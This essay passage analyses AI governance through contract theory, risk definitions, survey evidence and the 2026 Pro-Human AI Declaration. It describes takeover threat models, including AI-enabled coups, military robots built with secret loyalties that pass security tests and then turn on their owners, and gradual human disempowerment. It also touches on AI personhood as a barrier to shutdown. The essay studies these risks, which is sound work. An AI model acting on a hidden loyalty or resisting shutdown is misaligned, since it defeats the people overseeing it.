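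Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, defined ownership as the right to exclude others from an asset. In their example, a chef on a yacht could spend 100 learning to prepare a cuisine that a tycoon would value at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to split the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon. His share is 80, less than the training costs, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef splits the 240 only with the tycoon. His share is then 120, so he learns it. People who need an asset to do their work have reason to act in the interest of whoever can shut them out of it. A hospital or ministry that runs on one company's AI would be in much the same position as the chef.

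For example, suppose a company owns an advanced AI system and has agreed with a government only on safety tests. The system passes, and someone finds an unexpected use for it in public hospitals. Opening the system to the hospitals would gain the public 100 and earn the company nothing, while keeping it for paying customers would earn the company 40 and gain the public nothing.

The agreement does not mention hospitals, so the company decides whether they get the system. If talks with the government fail, the company still has its 40. Opening the system would raise the total to 100. If the two sides split the extra 60 evenly, the government pays the company 70 for access, and the public is left with 30. If the agreement had instead given the government control over every use it didn't mention, the government would have opened the system without paying, and the public would have kept the whole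 100. The hospitals get the system under the same safety clause in both cases, so the only difference is how the gain is divided.

Grossman and Hart's general result has the same form. Parties who share the same information and can renegotiate freely will settle on the efficient use of an asset whoever owns it, but ownership affects how they divide the proceeds, and that division influences what they do beforehand. Suppose the hospitals first had to spend 35 preparing their records, and no contract could cover the cost. They would expect only 30 back, so they would not prepare them. The company would keep its 40, but opening the system would have been worth 65 after the cost of preparation, so the parties together would miss a net gain of 25.

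Government control can also discourage the company from investing. If the company first had to spend 20 adapting the system, again without a contract to cover it, it would get nothing back under government control and would leave the system as it was. This is a reasonable argument for private ownership, and it is why the theory does not imply that owners should always have less control.

Grossman, Hart and Moore were explaining why one firm buys another. Others have since applied their idea to AI. For example, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies it to alignment, and *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies it to disputes between online platforms and people who use AI agents. Applying it to a coalition against catastrophe goes beyond all of this work, and the fit is imperfect because the coalition's members are not buying and selling the asset, and many people it affects have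 no say.

The minimalists can also reply that laws can still govern what the agreement leaves out. In Grossman and Hart's theory, an owner has only the rights that no contract has given away and no government has taken. A legislature that joins a coalition against extinction can still pass a competition law or tax AI profits. It could even take over a frontier developer, although Hart notes that buying a coal mine achieves little if its manager is indispensable, because the manager can then hold out for a huge salary. The government would face the same difficulty with the developer's researchers.

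This reply is good where the law is strong. But no legislature stands above the states, so each state keeps the residual rights over the AI on its territory. Within states, the companies can influence the legislature. Scott lists lobbying, research partnerships and the technical expertise regulators depend on as means of doing so. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that nobody can hold the industry accountable without first contending with the power of the largest firms. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that residual rights usually go to the parties with bargaining power, information and expertise, all of which frontier developers have.

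It is also unclear who could safely hold the rights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers this question for personal data. Companies with the residual right will exploit uses that nobody foresaw. Individuals with the right will tire of approving each new use, and an intermediary acting for them may serve its own interests or come under a company's influence. A coalition that wanted to settle the open choices in advance would have to solve the same problem on a much larger scale.

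### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Someone has to judge when the minimal criterion applies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) think AI developers have already taken that job for themselves. They compare AI with nuclear engineering, where Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, separated two tasks: experts estimate how large a risk is, and in a democracy the public and its representatives then decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit close to the ordinary risks of daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people.

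Khlaaf and Myers West found no such democratic decision for AI, and argue that companies and safety organisations have supplied the standards instead. Some proposed safety frameworks include a promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but do not define the term or give an acceptable probability. In established safety engineering, a system at the highest of four safety levels may fail only 0.001% to 0.01% of the times it is needed. Outsiders cannot check a promise that has no definition or number, and Khlaaf and Myers West call the result a "veneer of safety".

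Starr also separated societal risk, which concerns events that kill many people at once, from individual risk, the chance that any one person will die. He thought that autocracies and armed forces give too much weight to societal risk, and that democracies use both. The minimal criterion counts only societal risk. Scott cites a Brennan Center report in which Black people account for at least eight of ten known wrongful arrests that followed faulty facial recognition matches. A treaty against mass death would not apply to such arrests, however many there were.

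Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a "boundary object", an idea that lets groups work together because each can understand it differently. The White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights treated discrimination as a safety problem, while California's bill SB 1047 dealt mainly with mass casualties and major financial damage. A model could be safe by one document's standards but not the other's. At the British AI safety summit in 2023, the American vice-president Kamala Harris suggested that when an abusive partner threatens a woman with deepfake photographs, the threat is "existential for her". Wang reads this as raising the question "safety for whom?", which people lose sight of when they talk about humanity as a whole.

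The problem is worse because people disagree about whether concentrated power counts as a catastrophe. A state or company that expects to end up in control has the strongest motive to leave concentrated power out of the definition, and by then it may have the most influence over what the definition includes.

A minimalist could answer that the coalition should use words that leave little to interpret, such as "extinction", and ask a legislature to attach a number to the rest, as Starr wanted. That would keep the agreement short, but the members would then have to negotiate exactly what they disagree about. Extinction is also a poor legal test, because nobody could enforce the rule after someone had broken it. Regulators would have to act on warning signs, and choosing those takes the same judgement about acceptable risk that the simple word seemed to avoid.

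### Credibility for the companies that join

A company gives up almost nothing by signing a statement that contains no obligations. Müller and Spielkamp explain that extinction is an especially convenient subject because the company's profits are safe if AI remains controllable and will no longer matter if it does not. The company can therefore fund research on the distant danger and appear responsible without answering for the harm its products do now.

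Several critics go further and treat the warnings as a commercial strategy. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, thinks companies use them to justify restrictions on smaller rivals and gain influence over regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead emphasize a future danger to make present ones look small.

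Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the wording of the extinction statement, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The sequence fits his theory, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused her to push for this. A politician who wanted growth or feared American competition might have done the same.

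Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. He adds that the company leaders now giving warnings were already giving them before they had companies, and that the strategy would be a very stupid corporate plot.

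Alexander's evidence is strong against the claim that executives invented the danger, but weaker against the claim that companies benefit from joining, because they can benefit without planning to. Scott makes this point about testing and reporting rules, which the largest developers can easily afford but universities and small companies may not be able to. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* accepts that AI could cause many kinds of catastrophic harm, and asks why anyone lets private companies have such power over the future, a question that evidence of the risk doesn't answer.

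Signing can also make a company easier to embarrass. Kayser-Bril accuses the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 of duplicity because none of them observed it, a charge he could hardly have made if they had kept quiet. Campaigners can hold signatories to what they signed, though this is harder when the text is vague.

### Whether warnings crowd out present harms

Many critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday, and *Big bang, low bar* sets out to answer it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. The distraction claim is partly about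 psychology, so researchers can test it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments conducted with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter, though not every study included all three questions.

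Headlines about existential risk made participants more concerned about it. On a five-point scale, the headlines raised ratings of how capable participants thought AI was of causing such a risk by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. The equivalent ratings for those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study, and a smaller rise in the third was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

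The only sign of distraction came in the second study, where the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, that result was just short of statistical significance. In the third study, which had a larger sample, the change was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and indistinguishable from zero. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

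So the evidence, like the two earlier studies that Häggström reported, is against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. Later research suggests that the public cares too little about extinction for it to displace many other concerns. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found existential risk at the bottom of the public's concerns about AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial from March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms. Reading about extinction made them least willing to act.

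Five headlines cannot show whether crowding out occurs when a foundation divides its grants, a minister chooses which bill to introduce or a company decides which team to cut. Müller and Spielkamp's evidence does concern institutions. It includes $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, directed to AI safety research, but showing crowding out would require knowing where that money would otherwise have gone. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* makes a similar complaint on behalf of safety engineers, who fear that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines their work on the brittle systems people use today. Crowding out is more plausible in institutions than in a reader's mind because parliamentary sessions have a fixed number of hours and laboratories have a fixed number of researchers.

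### Leverage once the danger has passed

While people are afraid, a developer may need something from the rest of society, whether a licence, the cooperation of other governments, or permission to continue. Critics of a minimal agreement can argue that this is the time to bargain over the choices it leaves open, because the weaker parties will have less to offer once the developer has what it needs.

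The hospital example shows how much the timing could matter. Suppose this time that the government foresees the hospital use, and that the company cannot run the system without a licence. If they negotiate hospital use before the licence is granted, both sides get nothing if talks fail, so they have the full 100 to divide and an even split gives the public 50. If the government instead grants a permanent licence in return for safety tests and negotiates hospital use later, the company keeps its 40 even if those talks fail. An even split of the remaining 60 then gives the public 30, which is 20 less than it would have got from the earlier talks.

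Hart's lecture gives a real-world example of this problem. A power plant built next to a coal mine saves on transport but depends on that mine, which can charge heavily for any change the contract left out. The plant's owner can foresee this and may instead build at an equal distance from several mines. Similarly, a government could use several AI suppliers or keep enough capacity of its own. This would protect its later bargaining position without adding anything to the agreement on catastrophe. Smaller countries that cannot afford this would remain exposed.

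Minimalists also reply that the danger may never pass. If keeping AI safe is a permanent job, as Convergence Analysis's standard implies, developers will always need inspections, shared information and the consent of other states, so the weaker parties would still have some leverage. And if bargaining over hospitals put the safety tests at risk, a gain of 20 would not make up for it.

The argument also depends on the assumption that fear strengthens the weak. By contrast, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that fear of losing an arms race with China, together with fear of existential risk, has helped technologists lower the safety standards for military AI. A frightened public may demand a share of control, but it may also give more power to whoever promises protection.

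### Choices that nobody can reverse

A coalition cannot return later to every choice it puts off, because some decisions will settle matters for good. Scott points out that once other people have copied the weights of an AI model, the numerical settings that make it work, no one can retrieve or repair every copy. A single company can therefore decide for everyone whether a given system stays under anyone's control. MacAskill expects decisions on mining asteroids to set precedents for who owns resources far beyond the solar system, and warns that some opportunities to influence the future will close early.

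Minimalists reply that no other outcome is as irreversible as extinction, because it leaves no one to make later choices. This is a good reason to put preventing extinction first. It is less clearly a reason to postpone other goals, since a government can work on both, and a ruler whose AI systems could put down any revolt might also stay in power permanently.

Müller and Spielkamp add that the choices left open may affect survival. They suggest that human rights violations weaken democracy, which leaves a society unable to coordinate and therefore unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this route to collapse as plausible as misaligned AI, but acknowledge that the supposed neglect of such routes needs empirical study. If they are right about this route, a coalition that left rights and democracy for later would endanger the one goal it had agreed on.

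Yet settling the open choices early is also risky, because people might lock in the wrong answers. MacAskill thinks that committing today to any particular vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake, and prefers viatopia, a state in which many futures stay open. Minimalists can fairly say that a short agreement leaves more for later generations to decide, though critics will ask who in those generations will make the decisions.

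### Survival as a small part of what is at stake

MacAskill has a separate argument for wanting more than survival, which doesn't depend on anyone abusing power. On his figures of 80% for survival and 10% for quality, the future has an expected value of 0.8 × 10%, or 8% of the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%. So would a modest improvement in quality, from 10% to 12.5%, because 0.8 × 12.5% is also 10%.

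The assumed survival rate of 80% is lower than several published estimates imply. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill's introduction to his essays, cites estimates of extinction risk this century of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16%, which covers every kind of existential catastrophe. The first two estimates understate the risk as MacAskill defines it, because he also counts permanent disempowerment by AI as a failure to survive.

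A safety advocate who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will put the chance of survival much lower. For an improvement in quality to match the removal of all risk, quality would have to reach 10% divided by the chance of survival. That is 20% if the chance is 50%, and 100%, a perfect future, if the chance is 10%. MacAskill acknowledges that the argument fails for people who think doom very likely. The argument depends just as much on the 10% estimate for quality, which is harder to check. Someone who expected a surviving world to achieve 80% of what is feasible would find the two problems equally large.

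He also suspects that worlds in need of rescue tend to be bad ones. In an example with invented numbers, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The averages are the familiar 20% risk and 10% quality. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one, so the future they have saved is worth only 1.9% on average. This is a real worry for a coalition that succeeds at the last minute and has no other aims.

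MacAskill's calculation measures only the long-term future. He acknowledges that it leaves out obvious reasons to prevent a catastrophe, such as people not wanting to die or lose everyone they love. Members of a coalition will care a great deal about those reasons, which may also make the minimal goal achievable. He expects governments and the public to spend far more on survival once they see the danger, and finds no comparable demand for a better distant future.

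His greatest doubt is whether anyone can do much to improve that future. A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment or invest in alignment research, but fair rules on AI rights or the resources of space would need wide and probably international agreement. Work that takes years to mature might also come too late. He therefore claims only that improving the future is in the same range of priority as protecting it. One reader of his essay replied that preventing extinction often seems among the most reliable ways to help the future flourish. The reader gave the example of granting rights to digital beings, which might protect them from harm but could leave humans so outnumbered that they lost control.

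## Proposals to add limits on power to the minimal goal

Supporters of a short agreement who also fear a single owner of all advanced AI could change the text in at least three ways. They could count a seizure of power as a catastrophe, specify how the open choices will be made without making them in the agreement, or list more demands. Each change would answer some critics but make the agreement harder for some parties to sign.

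### Counting a seizure of power as a catastrophe

Widening the definition of catastrophe is the shortest way to add limits on power to the minimal goal. The best argument for doing so is that AI could make it much easier to take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought point out that someone who seizes power normally needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep working. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit declined to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader who could replace soldiers and officials with AI would not need their consent, so a very small group, or even one person, could carry out a coup in an established democracy.

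Davidson and colleagues describe three ways to seize power with AI. A head of state or a general could openly staff the army and the civil service with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass every security test, enter service and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking until nobody could stop them.

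They propose that developers enforce rules against such uses, audit models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. Safety advocates want some of these measures anyway. An auditor who can find a loyalty that an executive hid in a model is more likely to find a harmful goal that the model developed by accident.

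A clause against such coups might attract people who agree on little else, because most people who hold power are afraid of losing it. A president has reason to worry about hidden loyalties in a company's models, and the company's directors have reason to worry about a president taking over those models. A leader who is already in office and wants to stay would be harder to persuade. Any government would gladly forbid coups against itself, but the first route begins with a lawful government buying obedient machines, so the government would also have to accept limits on its own army.

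*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. Votes and consumer choices also matter, but less so once institutions can manage without the people making them. For instance, a government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less need for a healthy and educated population. The losses can reinforce one another, since companies that grow richer can influence both laws and opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Every step may be legal and profitable, yet humanity could permanently lose influence over the institutions it lives under.

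That outcome is already a permanent loss of human control, so the definition of catastrophe would not need to change. But deciding what an agreement should forbid is hard. An inspector can look for a secret loyalty, but gradual disempowerment would come from many acts, such as layoffs and government contracts, none of which disempowers humanity on its own. A treaty against it would have to cover employment, taxation and political spending, so it could no longer be short.

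Some safety measures also concentrate power. A worldwide halt needs someone with authority over every large data centre, and the AI Leviathan that Convergence Analysis considered would have far more authority. A definition of catastrophe that included "extreme concentration of power" could therefore cover some safety advocates' own proposals.

### How experts rated the danger

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts included academics, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers from banks and other large companies, according to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It was a Delphi study with three rounds, in which experts answered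 anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. Each expert estimated severity only for risks within their expertise. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia supported the study and reviewed its design.

The experts divided their probabilities among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophic, covered harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like privacy and democratic norms. They did this first for a world with no new measures against AI risks, and then for one in which companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives their average estimates for the five years to late 2030.

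| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Pragmatic measures reduced the expected danger from competition by more than half, but reduced the danger from power centralization by only about two fifths. One expert called power centralization perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The differences between neighbouring rows mean little, since the 95% interval for power centralization was 12% to 25% even before the measures. But when all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to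 weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

These numbers support a wider definition of catastrophe less than they appear to. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as AI-driven concentration of both power and resources, leading to unfair distribution and more inequality. An expert could have given that an 18% probability while thinking of monopoly profits and lost wages rather than a coup. The financial threshold is also low for a catastrophe, since Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. And the survey cannot settle whether concentrated power counts as a catastrophe, because its scale already gave "authoritarian lock-in" as an example of catastrophic harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

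A 10% threshold for inclusion would also cover environmental harm, at 12% with pragmatic measures, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%. Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks would qualify. AI ethicists might welcome such a definition, but the criterion would no longer be minimal. A coalition that wanted a narrow definition would do better to name particular acts, such as building secret loyalties into military systems.

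### Agreeing on how to decide

A coalition could instead leave the definition unchanged and protect the process people will later use to make the choices left open. MacAskill's viatopia is the most developed idea of this kind. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) describes it as a state that society passes through on the way to a near-best future. He thinks a society can agree to aim for this state before it knows its final destination, much as travellers lost in the wilderness can agree to climb to higher ground before they know where they should go.

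MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which designs an ideal society and aims straight for it. Many utopias proposed since Plato look horrible now, and he expects our descendants to think the same of ours. He is more sympathetic to the opposite approach of solving the most urgent problems one by one, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and the futurist Kevin Kelly called "protopianism". But he doubts that this will work when many huge problems arrive at once. People can't use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down to give themselves time to become wiser and better at coordinating. The minimal criterion has the same limitation, since it identifies the worst problem but gives no guidance on the others.

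To work out what the higher ground is, MacAskill borrows from Rawls, who listed "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including abundance, a low risk of catastrophe, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid wars. He also wants conditions that would help a society choose well. Options should stay open, better arguments should win public debates, people should be able and motivated to reflect on their values, and the arrangement should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

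Almost everyone wants a low risk of catastrophe, but people could reasonably reject most of the other demands. A church that believes God has revealed how to live may not want its central teachings under permanent review. People who want superintelligence permanently banned, or slavery to stay abolished, want to close an option. Better arguments can win only if people can tell which ones are better, and people with different moral views will propose different tests. The demand for stability also conflicts with the demand for open options, because a structure that is hard to overturn is a form of lock-in.

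The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar objection to Rawls in *Rawls on Justice* (1973), arguing that primary goods are not equally valuable for every conception of a good life. Extra wealth is more useful to an entrepreneur than to a monk. Likewise, open options and constant reflection will appeal more to a philosopher unsure of what is good than to a believer who is already sure.

Arel (2025), who supports viatopia, thinks in *Viatopia and Buy-In* that the main challenge may be persuading people to reflect before making any large change that is hard to reverse, and then to act on what the reflection recommended. Arel also asks why existing liberal democracy, with some extra safeguards, would not be enough, and answers that AI could greatly speed up some parts of the present system, such as the pursuit of profit or power, and make the whole system go badly wrong. Arel admits that democracies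 might cope if AI also improved their decisions. A country that adopted viatopia alone might fall behind less restrained rivals, so the idea would need international cooperation, as a halt would.

Arel hopes that viatopia would "gently encourage" society to converge on a happier, freer and morally wiser world. That will worry anyone who suspects that the organisers already know where they want the reflection to lead, since agreeing to the process would then mean agreeing to its result. A reader of Forethought's newsletter, commenting on a related essay, liked the concept of viatopia but found this line of thought "maybe allergic" to what is happening in the world now. Many AI ethicists would probably agree, because deciding well in the future doesn't help someone who has just been jailed over a faulty facial recognition match.

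A procedure can also favour one side without anyone designing it to. Suppose three countries with 10, 20 and 70 million adults vote on whether to build superintelligence. In the two smaller countries 60% are in favour, and in the largest 60% are against. If each country has one vote, the proposal passes by two votes to one. If each adult has one vote, 46 million are in favour and 54 million against, so it fails. Governments that could predict this would argue over the voting rule as hard as they would have argued over superintelligence itself. This is a reason to agree on procedures before anyone knows whom they will favour.

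Requiring democratic procedures would also make it harder for some states to join. A one-party state could sign a promise to avoid extinction without changing how it governs, but it could not easily promise a free public debate about who should control advanced AI.

### A longer list

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 has clauses on procedure, but its drafters also specified much of the outcome they wanted. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, brought them together. NBC News' *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026) names the Progressive Democrats of America, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the drafting groups. They worked on the text over several meetings, and a larger gathering in New Orleans then approved it.

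About 90 people attended, according to Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, and none of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. She places the meeting in early January, but Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) gives the dates as 26 to 28 January. The institute wrote the preamble itself. The principles come under five headings, which cover:

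- human control over AI
- limits on concentrated power
- childhood, family and other human experiences that AI could damage
- personal freedom, including privacy
- the duties and legal liability of AI companies

The published text has 33 principles, with seven, six, seven, six and seven under its five headings, in order. The institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), gives the same total, but Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports 34. The extra one may come from a version on the Future of Life Institute's conference website, which lists the principle about honest descriptions of AI capabilities twice.

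Most of the list goes well beyond the minimal criterion. Even on a generous count, only nine of the 33 principles protect against catastrophe: all those under the first heading, plus those on lock-in and on criminal penalties for catastrophic harm. The rest cover matters such as addictive chatbots, labels on AI-generated content, privacy and legal liability.

The declaration addresses the worry about power by opposing AI monopolies, calling for the benefits of AI to be shared broadly, and rejecting bailouts and exemptions from oversight for AI companies. It requires democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work and civic life, which no company or government may make alone. It also bars AI development from irreversibly limiting people's agency over their future, which resembles MacAskill's wish to keep options open. Another clause would prohibit superintelligence until scientists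 broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports developing it.

These clauses would settle several of the open choices in outline, but they leave much to interpretation. The monopoly clause opposes "AI monopolies that concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship". A lawyer could read this as covering all AI monopolies or only those that do all three things. The narrower reading might allow a developer with 90% of the market if it funded hundreds of start-ups.

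### Who signed, and what they agreed to

Nguyen had never seen a broader range of signatories on a political document. The signatories include the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Safety advocates, such as MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and longtime critics of the technology industry, such as the AI Now Institute's co-founder Meredith Whittaker, are both well represented. The conference website also listed staff from the conservative Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, but neither organisation is on the later list of endorsers that accompanies Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026).

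The large AI companies had no part in writing it. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because corporate interests had come to dominate other meetings she attended. The institute had done the opposite in 2017, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported the 23 principles that came out of its conference at Asilomar. Nguyen reports that nobody from the industry was invited to New Orleans, but the conference website lists Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety start-up Conjecture. The exclusion therefore seems to have applied to frontier developers and other big technology companies rather than to the whole industry.

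The organisations on the endorsers' list include no frontier developers or national governments. The declaration therefore unites people who want to restrain AI companies, but not the companies that would have to change their behaviour or the governments that could make them. By contrast, company leaders signed the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, though it didn't specify what they should do.

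The people who did sign agreed only with "the spirit" of the 33 principles, which committed them to less than the full list. A simple calculation suggests why the drafters wanted that phrase. Nguyen reports that even the least popular position won the approval of 94% of the people at the meeting. If each principle had 94% support and people objected to them independently, only 0.94³³, or about 13%, would accept the entire list. That is a pessimistic case, since 94% was the lowest figure. If the other 32 had 99% support each, about 68% would accept everything, but nearly a third of a friendly audience would still have had to refuse a text that bound them to every word.

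Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology and democracy, endorsed the declaration's vision but wrote that some provisions on liability and on keeping AI markets competitive would need elaboration. The reservation about competition is important because competitive markets are one of the main protections against concentrated power. The institute's president, Tomicah Tillemann, now leads the separate Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and plans to coordinate policy. That work could turn the declaration's general aims into specific policies, though doing so might reveal disagreements among its signatories.

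The poll accompanying the declaration also measured support for broad ideas. The Future of Life Institute ran it with the firm Tavern Research and published the results. They surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, after the New Orleans meeting, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Asked to choose between two visions of AI, 80% preferred human control and accountable companies, and 10% preferred fast progress with few rules. The first option was chosen by 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Donald Trump's.

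On power, 69% wanted to prevent monopolies and share the benefits broadly, while 16% thought that concentration was natural and that policy should not punish size. A 53-point lead is far too large to be a sampling error, but the wording probably contributed to it. The winning option combined two demands, so a voter who disliked both monopolies and redistribution had no good answer. The broader choice between visions similarly combined human control with protection for children and privacy. The poll is good evidence that many Americans of both parties want AI companies restrained, but weaker evidence that they would accept any particular restraint, because it had no question about what they would give up.

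### What the signatories mean by power

"Concentration of power" can mean different things to people who all oppose it. Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America complained to Nguyen about "continual economic maldistribution of wealth". Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, hoped that a coalition of unions, churches and others could press lawmakers harder than her union could alone. The campaign group Ekō wrote its own petition for the declaration. Ekō's *Pro Human Declaration* (2026) accuses billionaires of infiltrating government to keep AI unregulated, and tells readers that AI "belongs to all of us". Someone on the left could easily take that as an argument for public ownership.

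Conservatives in the same coalition often object to the same companies for a different reason. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes Amy Kremer, the leader of Humans First, another endorser of the declaration. She attacked the "Big Tech billionaires" who had removed Trump from their platforms and silenced people who questioned the official account of COVID. She objects to the companies' power over speech, and breaking up the billionaires' fortunes would not necessarily address that.

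The larger disagreement is about the power of the state. In May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a Humans First letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. Bannon had also signed the declaration, which calls for independent oversight of highly autonomous systems. A union leader who thinks the administration serves business could sincerely support the same clause as Bannon but see presidential approval as a new concentration of power, while Bannon could see it as a way to reduce an existing one.

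A government would probably apply the phrase to technology companies and foreign rivals before applying it to itself. The declaration rules out government decree as well as corporate decree to prevent this, which may also give governments a reason not to join. At an early Humans First meeting, the organiser Jeremy Ornstein warned that both billionaires and tyrants would lay claim to AI, as NBC News reported in *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. About a month later the group stopped being cross-party and became a conservative organisation. Kremer explained that the left and the right work differently and that "our lexicon is different".

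The phrase has some shared content, because all these people want to stop a few companies from controlling AI without oversight. It gives much less guidance on who should control AI instead. To settle that, the coalition would need more specific clauses, such as a limit on how much computing power one organisation may own, or a rule that no president can approve a model without the agreement of a second, independent body. Each clause could drive away members who are content with the general phrase.

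### The clause against AI personhood

One principle under the fourth heading rules out both granting AI systems legal personhood and designing them so that they deserve it. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which companies already have. Joe Allen, a former technology editor of Bannon's programme, told Nguyen he was surprised by how quickly people in New Orleans agreed on this and other points.

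There are good safety reasons for the clause. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* reports Bengio's warning that legal rights for AI could prevent people from shutting down dangerous systems. The historian Yuval Harari has called for a worldwide ban on AI personhood. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* suggests that the likely motive was liability, because a company could try to blame its AI system for a harm if the system were a legal person.

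But the clause also answers one of the open choices, whether AI systems can have moral standing, and many experts would hesitate to accept its answer. In the expert survey described earlier, 57% agreed that future AIs may deserve moral consideration for their own sake. Someone with that view might support a rule against building AI systems that deserve personhood. If a developer broke the rule and built a system that can suffer, though, the rest of the clause would still require the law to refuse it personhood. Someone who thinks the system could be wronged would see this as punishing the victim for the developer's offence.

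Legal personhood also comes in degrees. A company, for example, can own property and sue but cannot vote. A legislature might want to protect some AI systems from cruelty while keeping the power to switch them off. Defenders of the clause can reply that even a narrow right might grow, and that granting any rights while AI systems remain hard to control is reckless. The concern about control would justify a temporary ban, but the clause has no end date, which is awkward in a declaration that also opposes closing off humanity's future options.

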